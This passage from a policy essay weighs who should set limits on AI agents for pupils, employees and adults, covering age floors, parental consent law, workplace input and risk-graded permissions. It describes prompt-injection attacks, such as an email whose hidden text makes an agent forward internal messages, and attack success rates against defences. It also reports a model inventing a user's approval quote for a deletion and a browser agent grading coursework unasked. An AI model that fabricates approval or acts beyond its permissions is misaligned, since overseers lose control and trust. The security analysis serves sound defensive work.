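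Advocates reply that a provider needs to know only whether someone is old enough, not who they are. The Commission recommends that platforms choose the least intrusive method that works and never keep age-check data or reuse it for other purposes. It also recommends giving unregistered users the strictest settings. An agent provider could do the same for every user of unknown age and check ages only when age matters. The EU's data protection authorities list buying products and performing legal acts among the occasions for a check (EDPB (2025) gives the full list), and agents do both. An adult might need to show a passport to have the agent pay an electricity bill, but not to get a summary. This would reduce the loss of privacy but not eliminate it. The privacy objection is weak for school accounts, since the school already knows how old its pupils are.

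One set of limits for both a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old is also hard to defend, and none of the main instruments recommends it. The Children's Code has a standard on age-appropriate application and an annex on developmental stages, and the Commission wants minors to gain control over their settings gradually. A floor could vary by age, with no agent at all for young children and more freedom at 13 and 16.

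But adding age steps makes errors in estimating age more of a problem. A system that is often wrong by two years will rarely mistake a 7-year-old for an adult, yet it will often put a 15-year-old on the wrong side of a line at 16. Checking documents would settle more of these cases, but it would intrude more on privacy, and many younger teenagers don't carry any. Advocates therefore have to choose between a crude floor that providers can apply fairly reliably and a finer one that needs more data about every child.

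Parents may object that they know their own child better than a regulator does. Supporters of a fixed floor usually reply that societies already set minimums parents can't waive, such as rules on child labour and car seats, and that a floor leaves parents free to be stricter. A floor also protects children whose parents never open the settings. This argument is persuasive for serious harms, such as an agent giving a child's address to a stranger, but much less so when a parent wants a capable 16-year-old to use an agent to compare train fares and buy a ticket.

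A rule that nobody could lift might also stop an agent from submitting an essay that a disabled pupil had dictated. The Children's Code allows for a "compelling reason" in the child's best interests, but if an agent floor had such an exception, somebody would have to grant it. The more a floor covers, the more exceptions it will need, which is a reason to limit what it covers.

### The Friday tasks with a floor for children

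The floor would cover actions that could seriously harm the child or other children. On both the school laptop and the personal account, the 13-year-old's agent could not spend money, give out contact details, message strangers, collect classmates' records or reply to the two classmates under the pupil's name. A parent or school could still switch the agent off altogether.

The agent would have a protective default for the quiz, the video and the essay, similar to England's standards. It would explain the history question, offer hints and respond to the pupil's attempts, but it would not take the quiz, play the video or submit the essay. A teacher could allow more for a particular lesson or for a disabled pupil. The main practical difference from leaving the decision to the school is that the provider would have to keep the default in place on the personal account, where there is no teacher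 to ask.

An adult employee's agent could do all four work tasks, subject to the company's rules. If the employee were a 17-year-old apprentice, the floor would still apply at work, and a ban on spending would stop her agent from approving the supplier's invoice. Since the money belongs to the company, it would make more sense for the floor to cover only her own purchases and for her employer to decide whether her agent can approve the invoice.

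At home, the adult's agent could pay the bill, sign the consent form, buy the present and arrange to sell the bicycle, with whatever safeguards the provider applies to adults. If a 15-year-old were selling the bicycle, the agent could draft the advert but could not send a stranger the family's address, even if the teenager told it to.

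## The view that parents and users should decide

A floor that stops a 15-year-old's agent from giving out the family's address applies even when the parents are happy for a buyer to come to the house. Supporters of a fourth view would leave that decision to the family. They think whoever is affected by an agent's actions should set its limits. Parents or guardians would decide for children too young to do so, teenagers would gradually take over, and adults would decide for themselves. Employees would have a smaller say, because most of what an agent does at work affects the employer.

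### Why parents

The practical argument is that parents know the child better than providers or teachers do. A provider knows at most a child's date of birth, and a teacher may know the child for only one year in one subject. A parent may know that one child gives up as soon as help is available, while another works harder once someone has organized the to-do list.

Many parents also say they have a right to decide, whether or not they would choose better than a school. American law gives this claim some support. Bellwether's *What the Supreme Court’s Mahmoud v. Taylor Decision Means for Schools* (2025) cites *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, the 1925 case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law requiring parents to send their children to public school.

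The two arguments lead to different conclusions as a child grows up. If parents should decide because they understand the child's situation best, they should let the child decide once the child understands it better, which may happen early with new software. But if parents have a right to decide, they can insist on their choice until the child is 18.

### What COPPA requires

The main federal rule that gives American parents a say over children's software is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, usually called COPPA after the 1998 act behind it. It applies to companies that aim online services at children under 13, or that know they are collecting a child's personal information. Before collecting, using or disclosing that information, a company must notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent", for example through a signed form. Parents can later review what the company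 collected, have it deleted and stop further collection. The company can't require more information than an activity reasonably needs.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) updated these requirements and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) quotes the commission as saying in its commentary that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is not integral to a service and so requires consent.

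A provider that knowingly offered an agent to a 12-year-old would therefore need a parent's agreement before it collected the child's instructions. But COPPA regulates only data, so once the parent has agreed, it doesn't determine whether the agent may submit an essay or buy a game. It also stops applying when a child turns 13, so the parents of the 13-year-old with work due by Friday have no rights under it.

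#### When a school can consent instead

COPPA's text doesn't mention schools, but since 1999 the Federal Trade Commission has accepted that a school can consent on parents' behalf. Its guidance limits this to companies that collect pupils' information for an educational purpose "and for no other commercial purpose". A district could consent to an agent that makes practice questions from a pupil's notes, but not if the agent's provider also used the notes to target advertising.

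In 2024 the commission proposed writing this exception into the rule, but later left it out because the Department of Education was planning changes to FERPA, the law on student records, that might conflict with it. Schools can still consent under the old guidance, K-12 Dive reports, but the legal basis is uncertain. Ferguson wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that he saw nothing in the act that limits parents' right to consent when their children are online at school. He withheld a final judgment, and became the commission's chairman the following January. By February 2026 the commission was considering further changes to the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Won’t Bring Privacy Cases Over Age Verification Tech* (2026). If Ferguson's reading prevailed, a school would need each parent's consent before a pupil under 13 could use an agent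 covered by COPPA.

Courts have been more willing to accept consent through schools. In New Mexico's case against Google, a federal court ruled that the law requires only reasonable efforts, though direct notice to parents might be preferable "in a perfect world", SecurityWeek reported. Google made a similar argument in July 2025 when it asked a court to dismiss a class action by parents, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025).

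Parents who can refuse an agent only by keeping their child out of a lesson don't really have a choice. A case about IXL, which sells learning software to school districts, shows how weak a parent's consent can be. In IXL's contracts, districts stated that they could consent to data collection for parents. Miller Nash's *Ninth Circuit Makes Arbitration Easier* explains that in April 2026 a federal appeals court did not accept this as proof that districts could also commit parents to arbitration, which would keep their complaints out of court. But the court found it plausible that parents had accepted IXL's terms themselves by letting their children keep using the software once they knew the terms. The parents replied that schools required the software. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether their acceptance was voluntary, and left it to the parents to prove that it wasn't.

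### When home and school disagree

Some of these disagreements are already bitter. *A battle is brewing over classroom device use in school districts* (Wild, Faheid and Kirkos, 2026) describes a father who said his second-grade daughter fell silent mid-sentence while scrolling through a maths app on her school Chromebook. Districts have resisted parents who want their children off school technology, according to the Associated Press' *Some Parents Don't Want Their Kids to Use Tech at School* (2026). Plaintiffs in a lawsuit over Google's education products complained that students cannot opt out, Government Technology reported. Google called the allegations false and said it requires schools to get parents' consent "when needed".

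Under American constitutional law, the school usually wins if it wants the tool and the parent doesn't. Courts have generally held that parents may choose a school but can't dictate what a public school teaches. But in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that schools must in some circumstances let parents withdraw their children from lessons on religious grounds, as K-12 Dive reported. That decision probably wouldn't help a parent who objects because they think an agent will stop their child from learning history.

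Florida has gone further than the courts require. *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the state's Board of Education approved rules in September under which parents must opt in before pupils interact directly with AI teaching tools. The text that went to the board, the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, gives districts until July 2027 to adopt it. A school must tell parents which tool it has approved, for which grades and subjects, and how pupils will interact with it. Children whose parents don't opt in must get an alternative without AI that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access". This makes refusal practical, since otherwise a child might spend the lesson doing nothing.

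Florida's opt-in gives parents a veto but doesn't let them demand an agent that the school has rejected, so an agent runs on a school account only if both agree. This is a sensible rule for shared control, but homework complicates it. Suppose a parent lets a 16-year-old use an agent at home and the school has banned agents for the history essay. The parent can decide whether the teenager uses the agent, but the teacher can still refuse to mark the essay. Other people use the mark to judge what the pupil knows, and a parent can't give permission on those people's behalf.

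Parents also disagree with one another. Altavena's *Why the backlash to ed tech can be overhyped like ed tech* (2026) cites polls in which a quiet majority support classroom laptops and AI tools if there are guardrails, and many want their children to learn about AI for the job market. *Students, Families, and Educators Should Decide the Future of AI in Schools*, an opinion piece in Philly's 7th Ward by a school principal and an education consultant, calls for families and pupils to help decide which tools a school adopts. The principal and consultant worry that poorer communities often get new products first and have the least say over them. Consultation would help give those communities a say, but a majority can still choose an agent that a particular family objects to, so that family would also need an opt-in.

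### Teenagers and evolving capacities

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child asks governments to respect parents' guidance, provided it is consistent with the child's "evolving capacities". On this reading, the rights belong to the child, and parents help the child use them until the child no longer needs help. In the English case *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords applied a similar idea to medicine, holding that a parent's right to decide on treatment ends once a child under 16 understands enough to decide.

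For agents, the argument is partly that teenagers need practice setting limits. Someone who has never set a spending limit will probably set a poor one the first time. OpenAI ends parental controls when a user turns 18, so a teenager whose parents made every choice would have to take over all of them at once. A family could instead hand over control in steps. At 13, the parent might choose the limits and explain them. At 15, the teenager might propose changes for the parent to approve, and by 17 the teenager might set everything except a cap on spending.

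Rules for school devices already use steps like these. The Utah State Board of Education's *Classroom Technology and Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a June draft, would let middle-school pupils take a school device home only if a parent agrees in writing, while high-school pupils could take one home unless a parent objects. Parents have the final say at both ages, but older pupils have permission by default. The draft is stricter about AI, because even pupils in grades 9 to 12 would need a parent's written consent to take one of Utah's AI sandbox courses.

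ChatGPT for Teens has no such steps, so a 13-year-old can unlink from a parent as freely as a 17-year-old can. That freedom suits most 17-year-olds, but it gives a 13-year-old more control than either the parental-rights argument or the argument from capacities supports.

#### What monitoring costs

Parents who can't change a setting may want to monitor what their child does instead. Utah's draft would give parents their child's browsing history and account credentials on request. Florida's rule requires AI tools to keep records of pupils' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can see them.

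An agent's records can reveal far more than a list of websites would. They might include a question about sexuality, a search for help because of something a parent has done, or a message from a friend in trouble who never agreed to be monitored. A teenager who expects a parent to read these records may stop asking the agent such questions, or move to an account the parent doesn't know about.

Monitoring may also tell parents less than they hope. In a study of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds, published in 2000, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents' knowledge of their children's lives came mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from the parents' checking or rules. The study predates smartphones, and because it was correlational, it can't show that monitoring makes teenagers secretive. But it suggests that parents who damage a teenager's trust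 could lose their better source of information.

OpenAI tries to avoid this by keeping conversations private. In *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*, Ticong (2026) writes that this choice gives families some control without making the chatbot "a monitoring tool". OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes an exception for signs of self-harm. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and OpenAI alerts the parent if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. Parents could get a similar alert when an agent tries to spend money or arrange a meeting, without seeing everything else it did.

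### Adults at home

Adults are entitled to make their own choices without first showing that they choose well. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for the adult's own good. If someone lets an agent pay the electricity bill without asking and it pays twice, the mistake is irritating, but the money is their own. A provider might warn them, but on this view it should not forbid the setting.

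Autonomy also includes the freedom to restrict oneself. A person who overspends late at night might want a spending cap that takes a day to lift. Providers therefore need to offer real controls. The ChatGPT agent mode that Michael and Roesner tested had no permission settings for its remote browser, so by this standard it gave users too little freedom to refuse it permissions.

Mill's limit matters as soon as the agent deals with anyone else. Someone using an agent to sell a bicycle can accept the risk of giving out their home address, but their flatmate hasn't accepted it. The seller also can't consent on the buyer's behalf to the agent misdescribing the brakes. Nearly everything that makes an agent more useful than a chatbot, such as sending messages, booking and negotiating, involves other people. The argument from autonomy is therefore strongest for private tasks like sorting files, and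 applies to less of what agents do than it first seems to.

### What employees can still decide

At work, the accounts and data belong to the company, so it can refuse an employee who wants her agent to send client quotes without approval. The principle that users should decide still applies to some extent to monitoring and to changes in how she does her job, because she has to live with them.

In Germany, the Works Constitution Act requires employers to get the agreement of their works council, a body elected by employees, before introducing technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The tamper-proof record that Nadella proposes would therefore normally require the council's agreement, because a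 log of what an employee's agent did also records what she told it to do.

The council's power depends on what the employer can see. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer had no access to the records. If a company used a managed agent with a central log, the council could negotiate who reads the log, how long the company keeps it and whether managers may use it in appraisals. The council couldn't use this power to decide which prices the agent may quote, and workplaces that haven't elected a council don't have the power.

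Elsewhere employees depend more on unions. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with Hollywood studios, a company couldn't require writers to use AI software, and writers needed the company's consent to use it.

That asymmetry makes sense for agents too. An employee who delegates work to an agent exposes the company's data, so the company has a reason to object. If she writes the monthly report herself instead, the company may lose some time, but she keeps the skill and can answer for the figures. The right to refuse matters most if the company would blame her for the agent's mistakes. An employee with a disability has a stronger claim to delegate, since she may be legally entitled to software that makes the job possible.

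The Massachusetts Teachers Association's sample contract language covers school support staff and university employees as well as teachers. The union also offers local school boards a sample resolution for a moratorium on AI that pupils use. That resolution goes beyond union members' own work, so a parent who wants a child to use an agent could fairly object that teachers don't speak for the family.

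### What American workers say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. The Stanford team recruited them between January and May 2025 through LinkedIn and two online work platforms, Prolific and Upwork. Participants first talked about their jobs in a recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew. Before rating a task, they had to consider whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job.

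Participants first rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). The average was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only about 6% averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for high-value work. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. One participant asked for help with the tedious parts but said, "No content creation."

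Workers also rated how much human involvement each task needed, from 1 (the agent works alone) to 5 (it can't work without continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Fifty-two AI experts then rated the same tasks. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

These results count against one setting for a whole company, because people in the same job may want an agent to handle their timesheets but not their clients. They are weaker evidence that employees want to set an agent's permissions themselves. The survey asked how much collaboration a task would need, and someone who chose an equal partnership might be content for the employer to write the rules. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some participants may have hidden their views because they feared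 for their jobs or suspected surveillance. The expert ratings are nearly two years old, and agents have improved so much that the gap between how much collaboration workers want and how much the software needs has probably widened.

Employees may also say they want more control than they exercise when they are busy or tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that time and fatigue affect how closely people watch an agent.

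### Too many choices

The obvious objection is that this view gives people decisions they can't make well. A parent with two children at different schools might get a dozen notices a year, each about a product that neither the parent nor the teacher has used. When the FTC left the school exception out of its rule, PIPC, a student privacy group, warned that moving away from school consent would make parents evaluate the complicated risks of companies' data collection. It also cited the School Superintendents Association, which feared teachers would give up on the tools. In her dissent in *Mahmoud*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor predicted that opt-outs would "impose impossible administrative burdens on schools", according to Fox News.

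Supporters can reply that a hard choice doesn't become easier when a provider makes it, and that the provider has a product to sell. They can also propose giving parents and users fewer choices. Goldman suggests in *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* that states pass laws that remove the need for individual parents' consent and, in return, hold education companies to strict minimum practices. Parents then wouldn't have to study data contracts and could concentrate on questions they can judge, such as whether a child's agent may spend money. An adult at home could start from a cautious preset and change only the settings that get in the way.

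This reply is persuasive about data, but it still requires somebody else to make part of the decision. It also leaves open what the agent may do before the parent or user has chosen. The answer most consistent with this view is to keep the agent off until they choose, as Florida does. A child may then go without it because a parent missed the form or couldn't read it, and those may be the children with the least help at home. How well people choose when asked is a separate question, which depends on evidence about how they use such settings.

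### The Friday tasks when parents and users decide

The agent on the school laptop stays off until the school approves it and a parent opts in. The parent can then narrow what the school allows, for example by letting the agent explain the history question but not take the maths quiz. If the parent says no, the school provides another way to do the work. The pupil writes the replies to the two classmates, because neither the pupil nor the parent can consent on their behalf to a discussion with software.

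On a personal account, the parent of a 13-year-old decides about the quiz, the video and the essay, ideally with the pupil present. The parent may let the agent write the essay, but the teacher may then decline to mark it. At 17, the pupil would make these decisions, though the parent might still get a notice if the agent tried to spend money.

The company decides whether an employee's agent may send quotes to clients or approve suppliers' invoices. The employee decides whether to use the agent for reports and timesheets, and a works council or union negotiates who can read the agent's activity log.

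At home, the agent asks the adult to choose its limits before it does anything. If the adult wants, it can then pay the bill and buy the present without further approval. The adult can also have the agent fill in the consent form, but should read it before the agent signs, because the school relies on the signature to mean that a parent has read about the trip. For the bicycle, the adult can let the agent give out the address after checking with anyone else who lives there.

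## The view that the risk of the action should decide, for everyone alike

On a fifth view, which comes mostly from computer security, an agent's limits should depend on the risk of the action, whoever requests it. An agent that sends a stranger to a family's door creates the same danger whether a 15-year-old, a parent or an employee working from home gave the instruction. A payment, a deletion or a message to a stranger would require the same check on a school laptop, a company laptop and a home computer. Reading a calendar would require no check on any of them.

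A provider could apply such limits without knowing anyone's age or waiting for an administrator or a parent to choose. The limits would also protect people whom the other views largely leave to protect themselves, such as the adult selling a bicycle. They would still work when someone other than the user takes control of the agent.

### How a web page can take over an agent

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker doesn't need to know whose inbox it is and can send the same email to a thousand people.

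The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request and the text of the email in the same stream, so the model itself has to infer which sentences are instructions. Pirch and colleagues found this design in all four open-source agents they tested.

Browser agents are especially exposed to attack because any page or advert can carry instructions and the agent is often signed in to the user's accounts. Since 1995 browsers have followed the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's contents, such as a bank account open in another tab. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, studied seven browsers with agents and found that four gave attackers a possible way around the policy. In a test attack on one of them, ChatGPT Atlas, a website took information from another site on the same page. Kohlbrenner said in the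 University of Washington's announcement that browser agents "aren't ready for the public." Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, though the least risky one, Firefox's AI Mode, could also do the least.

None of this depends on who the user is. A pupil's agent that reads a class discussion and an employee's agent that reads an inbox both take in text that other people wrote.

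### Where the defences stand

Providers have made these attacks much harder. In September Anthropic published tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. None succeeded in "auto mode", which checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

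Those browser tests reused attacks that had worked on an older model, and attackers who can revise their attacks do better. In Anthropic's coding tests, an attacking program that had trained on the same 40 scenarios got 200 attempts at each and succeeded at least once in 36 of them, even with the check on incoming text switched on. Anthropic considers this test unusually favorable to the attacker. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports a similar gap across seven models. Fixed attacks succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, and revised ones succeeded on 31% to 95%.

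A school or company would also struggle to compare products. VentureBeat reported that by mid-2026, Google had published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and OpenAI had published a single score for one type of connection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Willison (2026) wrote in June that training models to resist these attacks appears to work. He still wouldn't recommend a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out that a better attacker could succeed. The core of the security case is that if nobody can promise an agent will never be hijacked, its permissions should limit what a hijacked agent can do.

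Early evidence suggests that such limits help when software outside the model enforces them. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks succeeded about 4% of the time against one such system. The rate did not rise when the attacker adapted, but the test used only one handmade adaptive attack.

### Why universities warn staff and students alike

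Universities have students and staff on the same network, so they face the problems of both schools and employers. Their security advice makes little distinction between the two groups. The University of Kansas tells everyone to give agents the minimum access a task needs and to keep them out of open sessions in clinical, personnel, finance and research systems.

The University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* (2025) describes a faculty member whose browser agent fills in a grant application on a convincing fake site and hands over sensitive information. It advises all users to keep agents away from confidential information for now and to require a final confirmation before high-stakes actions. The University of Missouri System asks people not to open the learning platform Canvas with an unapproved agent, partly because Perplexity's Comet browser reportedly logged in to Canvas and began grading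 work and writing feedback without being asked.

### How to grade an action

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), proposes different permissions for low and high stakes. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, an agent could hold standing permissions. In high-stakes fields such as healthcare, it would get access only when a task needs it and only until the task ends, with a person's approval where appropriate. If a reversible step fails, the system can reassign it automatically, but a failure in a critical, irreversible step should end the task or bring in a person.

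To apply this view to everyday tasks, someone has to decide which actions count as high-stakes. The main criteria are whether anyone can undo the action, whom else it affects, how much it costs, and how sensitive the data is.

#### Whether anyone can undo it

Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which isn't. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say an action can be truly undone only if there is a full record of how things were before, the person can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

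A sent email fails the last condition as soon as somebody reads it. Even a shared file can be hard to restore. If a colleague adds a page after an agent edits the file, restoring the old copy deletes that page too.

A small change to the software can make some actions safer. If an agent saves a copy of a private file before editing it, the edit can be undone, and a mail program that holds each message for ten minutes gives the user time to cancel it. A provider could then allow some actions that would otherwise need approval.

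#### Who else it affects, and what it costs

A reversible action can still do serious harm. A shop may refund a mistaken purchase after a week, but the buyer may have needed the money for rent before then. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use reversibility in addition to other measures of severity.

*WebGuard* (2025), a project on safety checks for web agents, uses several criteria to rate an action's risk. Low-risk actions have minor, reversible consequences for the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart. High-risk actions have serious or permanent effects, which may reach other people or raise legal, financial or ethical problems. Examples include deleting an account, sending an email and scheduling a test drive, which is free for the user but requires someone at the dealership to be there.

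Yan derived the categories of consequence, such as spending and deleting, from three separate measures: what the action does, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action reaches beyond the user's own accounts.

#### Who decides the grade

People agree fairly well on what a tool does. Three people independently labelled 120 tools for Yan, with agreement of about 0.9 on scales where 1 is perfect. It is harder to settle whether the result can be undone. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help, the ratings matched the project's own draft for only 75, and most of the others were stricter. Some of the differences depended on whether an outsider might have noticed the change. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured agreement differently.

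Software that assigns the risk grades also makes mistakes. Yan had a language model sort tools by their descriptions, then simulated a rule blocking each type of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Browser agents' actions are even harder to grade because most of them are clicks. A click can open a menu or confirm a destructive operation, as *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out, so the software has to interpret the page before it can grade the click.

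Risk also depends on what the agent has already done. An email is more dangerous after the agent has opened a personnel file, because the email could carry the file's contents. Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that restricts sending more tightly once the agent has read data. They replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that the gate would have required approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify. A simpler gate that only separated reading from writing would have required it for 18. The stricter gate produced only nine more prompts across 1,209 ordinary runs, but both gates prompted about 1.6 times per run. The whole improvement came from treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out.

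### Eight actions, graded

Applied to pupils and employees, these criteria give roughly the following defaults.

| Action | Pupil's example | Employee's example | What is at stake | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a calendar | Lesson times | Team meetings | Nothing changes and the data is rarely sensitive | Allow |
| Draft a text | History essay | Monthly report | The user can discard it | Allow |
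| Submit routine work | History essay | Timesheet | The recipient can usually send it back | Allow |
| Open a private record | Class roster | Personnel file | Nobody can take back a leak | Ask |
| Email a known person | Teacher | Client | The recipient may act on it | Ask |
| Give a stranger personal details | Home address | Colleague's mobile number | Someone could come to harm | Ask every time |
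| Buy something | Revision guide | Software licence | Money, and whether there is a refund | Allow small refundable purchases, otherwise ask |
| Change a shared record | Group project file | Customer's account | Other people rely on it | Ask |

For most of these actions, it makes sense to treat pupils and employees alike. A class roster and a personnel file both hold other people's information, and a hijacked agent could leak either. It would be odd to protect the personnel file but not the roster just because the agent reading the roster belongs to a child.

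The same action can have more serious consequences for some users than for others, though. A wrong price in an email to a client might cost a company thousands, while a muddled email to a teacher might require only an apology. A $50 purchase is trivial for most companies but a lot of money for most 13-year-olds. Supporters can keep the same rule for everyone and base the spending limit on the account's budget. This requires some information about the user, but not whether they are at school or at work.

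An ask rule must also get its answer directly from a person. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Fable 5.1, it found a rare case in which a deletion needed the user's explicit approval and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. The table also doesn't determine which person should answer. If the software always asks the user, a 13-year-old decides whether to release the family's address.

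### The homework problem

The third row groups the history essay with the timesheet, which is correct by the criteria for risk. Submitting either one costs nothing and reveals no private information, and the user can usually send a corrected version if there is a mistake. Submitting a quiz that allows only one attempt is harder to reverse, so the agent should ask first.

Grading actions more strictly makes little difference. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets out twelve classes of action for financial firms, and rates drafting as fully reversible and submitting work inside the organisation as semi-reversible. If a school used this scale and required approval for anything semi-reversible, the agent would ask the pupil for approval before submitting an essay, and the pupil would give it.

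An agent that writes a pupil's essay on request hasn't malfunctioned or been hijacked, so the view permits this use, even though it is the one that worries schools most.

#### Leaving homework to teachers

One response is to accept this result and hold that permissions exist to prevent dangerous actions, while cheating is a matter for teachers, as it was before agents. The universities' advice already works this way. Toronto gives everyone the same security warnings but adds a rule, only for students, that an assignment's ban on automated tools covers browser agents. Missouri suggests paper quizzes, in-class work, and recordings of up to five minutes in which students explain how they reached an answer.

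This could work well for tests, which a teacher can supervise. It works less well for practice at home, which pupils are meant to do without supervision. A teacher could move all the practice into lessons, but that would leave less time for teaching.

#### Counting lost learning as a harm

Supporters can instead argue that the grading left out a kind of harm. An agent's action counts as risky if it harms the user's bank balance, so it should also count as risky if it harms the user's education. Submitting the essay would then move from "allow" to "ask" or "never", and risk would still decide the permission. *WebGuard*'s definitions leave some room for this, since a low-risk action must pose no ethical risk, and handing in someone else's work as one's own arguably poses one.

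But unlike the other harms in the table, this one accumulates. A single wrong payment can be a disaster, while delegating a single essay does a pupil very little harm. The damage comes from delegating essays all year, and a system that grades each action separately would approve every one. It would need to keep count, as Waghmare and Sufi's gate keeps track of what an agent has read.

The larger difficulty is that the harm can't be identified from the action alone. A $500 payment is the same amount whoever makes it, but whether someone misses out on learning when an agent submits a form depends on why the form was required. The employee learns nothing from filling in her timesheet, so her agent can submit it without that harm. But her employer may also require a fire-safety course that ends with a quiz, and if her agent takes the quiz for her, she won't have learned where the exits are.

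Counting lost learning therefore makes the rule depend on the purpose of the task, not on the building or the user's age. The fire-safety quiz at work should get the pupil's rule, and a pupil's lunch order at school should get the timesheet's rule. In practice the setting still matters, because software can't detect a task's purpose directly. Its best clues are that an account belongs to a school or that a page belongs to a learning platform. An administrator could provide a better clue by labelling the fire-safety course as training.

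A supporter who accepts this ends up with two sets of limits. The first covers payments, private records and messages to strangers, and applies to everyone. The second applies where people are supposed to be learning, and its strictness should depend on how much they actually lose when an agent does the work.

### The Friday tasks graded by risk

The employee's agent writes the monthly report and submits the timesheet without asking. It asks before sending the client quote, approving the supplier's invoice, or opening a personnel file while looking for figures.

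At home, the agent can pay the electricity bill without asking only if the amount is small and the company would refund a mistake. It can also buy a modest present without asking if the shop would take it back. It can fill in a school consent form but asks before signing, because the school will act on the signature. It can write an advert for a bicycle but asks each time before giving anyone the address.

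The 13-year-old's agent follows the same rules as the employee's. It asks before it opens the class roster and before it replies to the two classmates, since they will read and answer what it writes. It also asks before it submits the maths quiz if the quiz allows only one attempt. It plays the history video and writes the essay without asking. The rule that covers the employee's timesheet also covers handing in the essay. If lost learning counts as a harm, the agent stops before the quiz, the video and the essay, as long as someone has told it they are schoolwork.

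## Does having an agent do the work cost learning, and only for pupils?

The argument that pupils' agents should be off by default because schoolwork is for learning depends on two assumptions: that a pupil who hands over a history essay learns less history, and that an employee who hands over a monthly report loses little that she or her company needs. If both are true, schools and companies should start with different settings. If pupils learn just as much when they delegate, their agents need only the safeguards on payments and private records that everybody's agents need. If employees lose as much as pupils do, school versus work is the wrong basis for different defaults.

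Most of the evidence comes from pupils and university students using chatbots. Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile, which is a lot for a change in teaching. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomised education trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

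### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes had four 90-minute maths sessions each. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on problems and took a closed-book exam on very similar ones.

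Only the practice differed between classes. Some pupils had just their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but included teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The difference was about 5 marks out of 100, because the exam was hard and the pupils without AI averaged only 32. The GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the pupils without AI.

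Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. The GPT Base pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have taught pupils the wrong method, but the exam loss was no clearer on topics where it made more errors of logic, the more common kind. The conclusion matters now because current models rarely get school maths wrong. A better model would remove the errors but make copying more tempting.

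The pupils didn't notice the loss. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the other pupils, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done.

The trial covered one school and about 15% of a term's maths, and pupils sat the exam straight after practising. It is good evidence about what pupils learn in a lesson, but much weaker evidence about what they learn from a year of homework.

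### Tutors in ordinary classes

Later trials have mostly tested AI that teachers put into their lessons, usually set up to coach.

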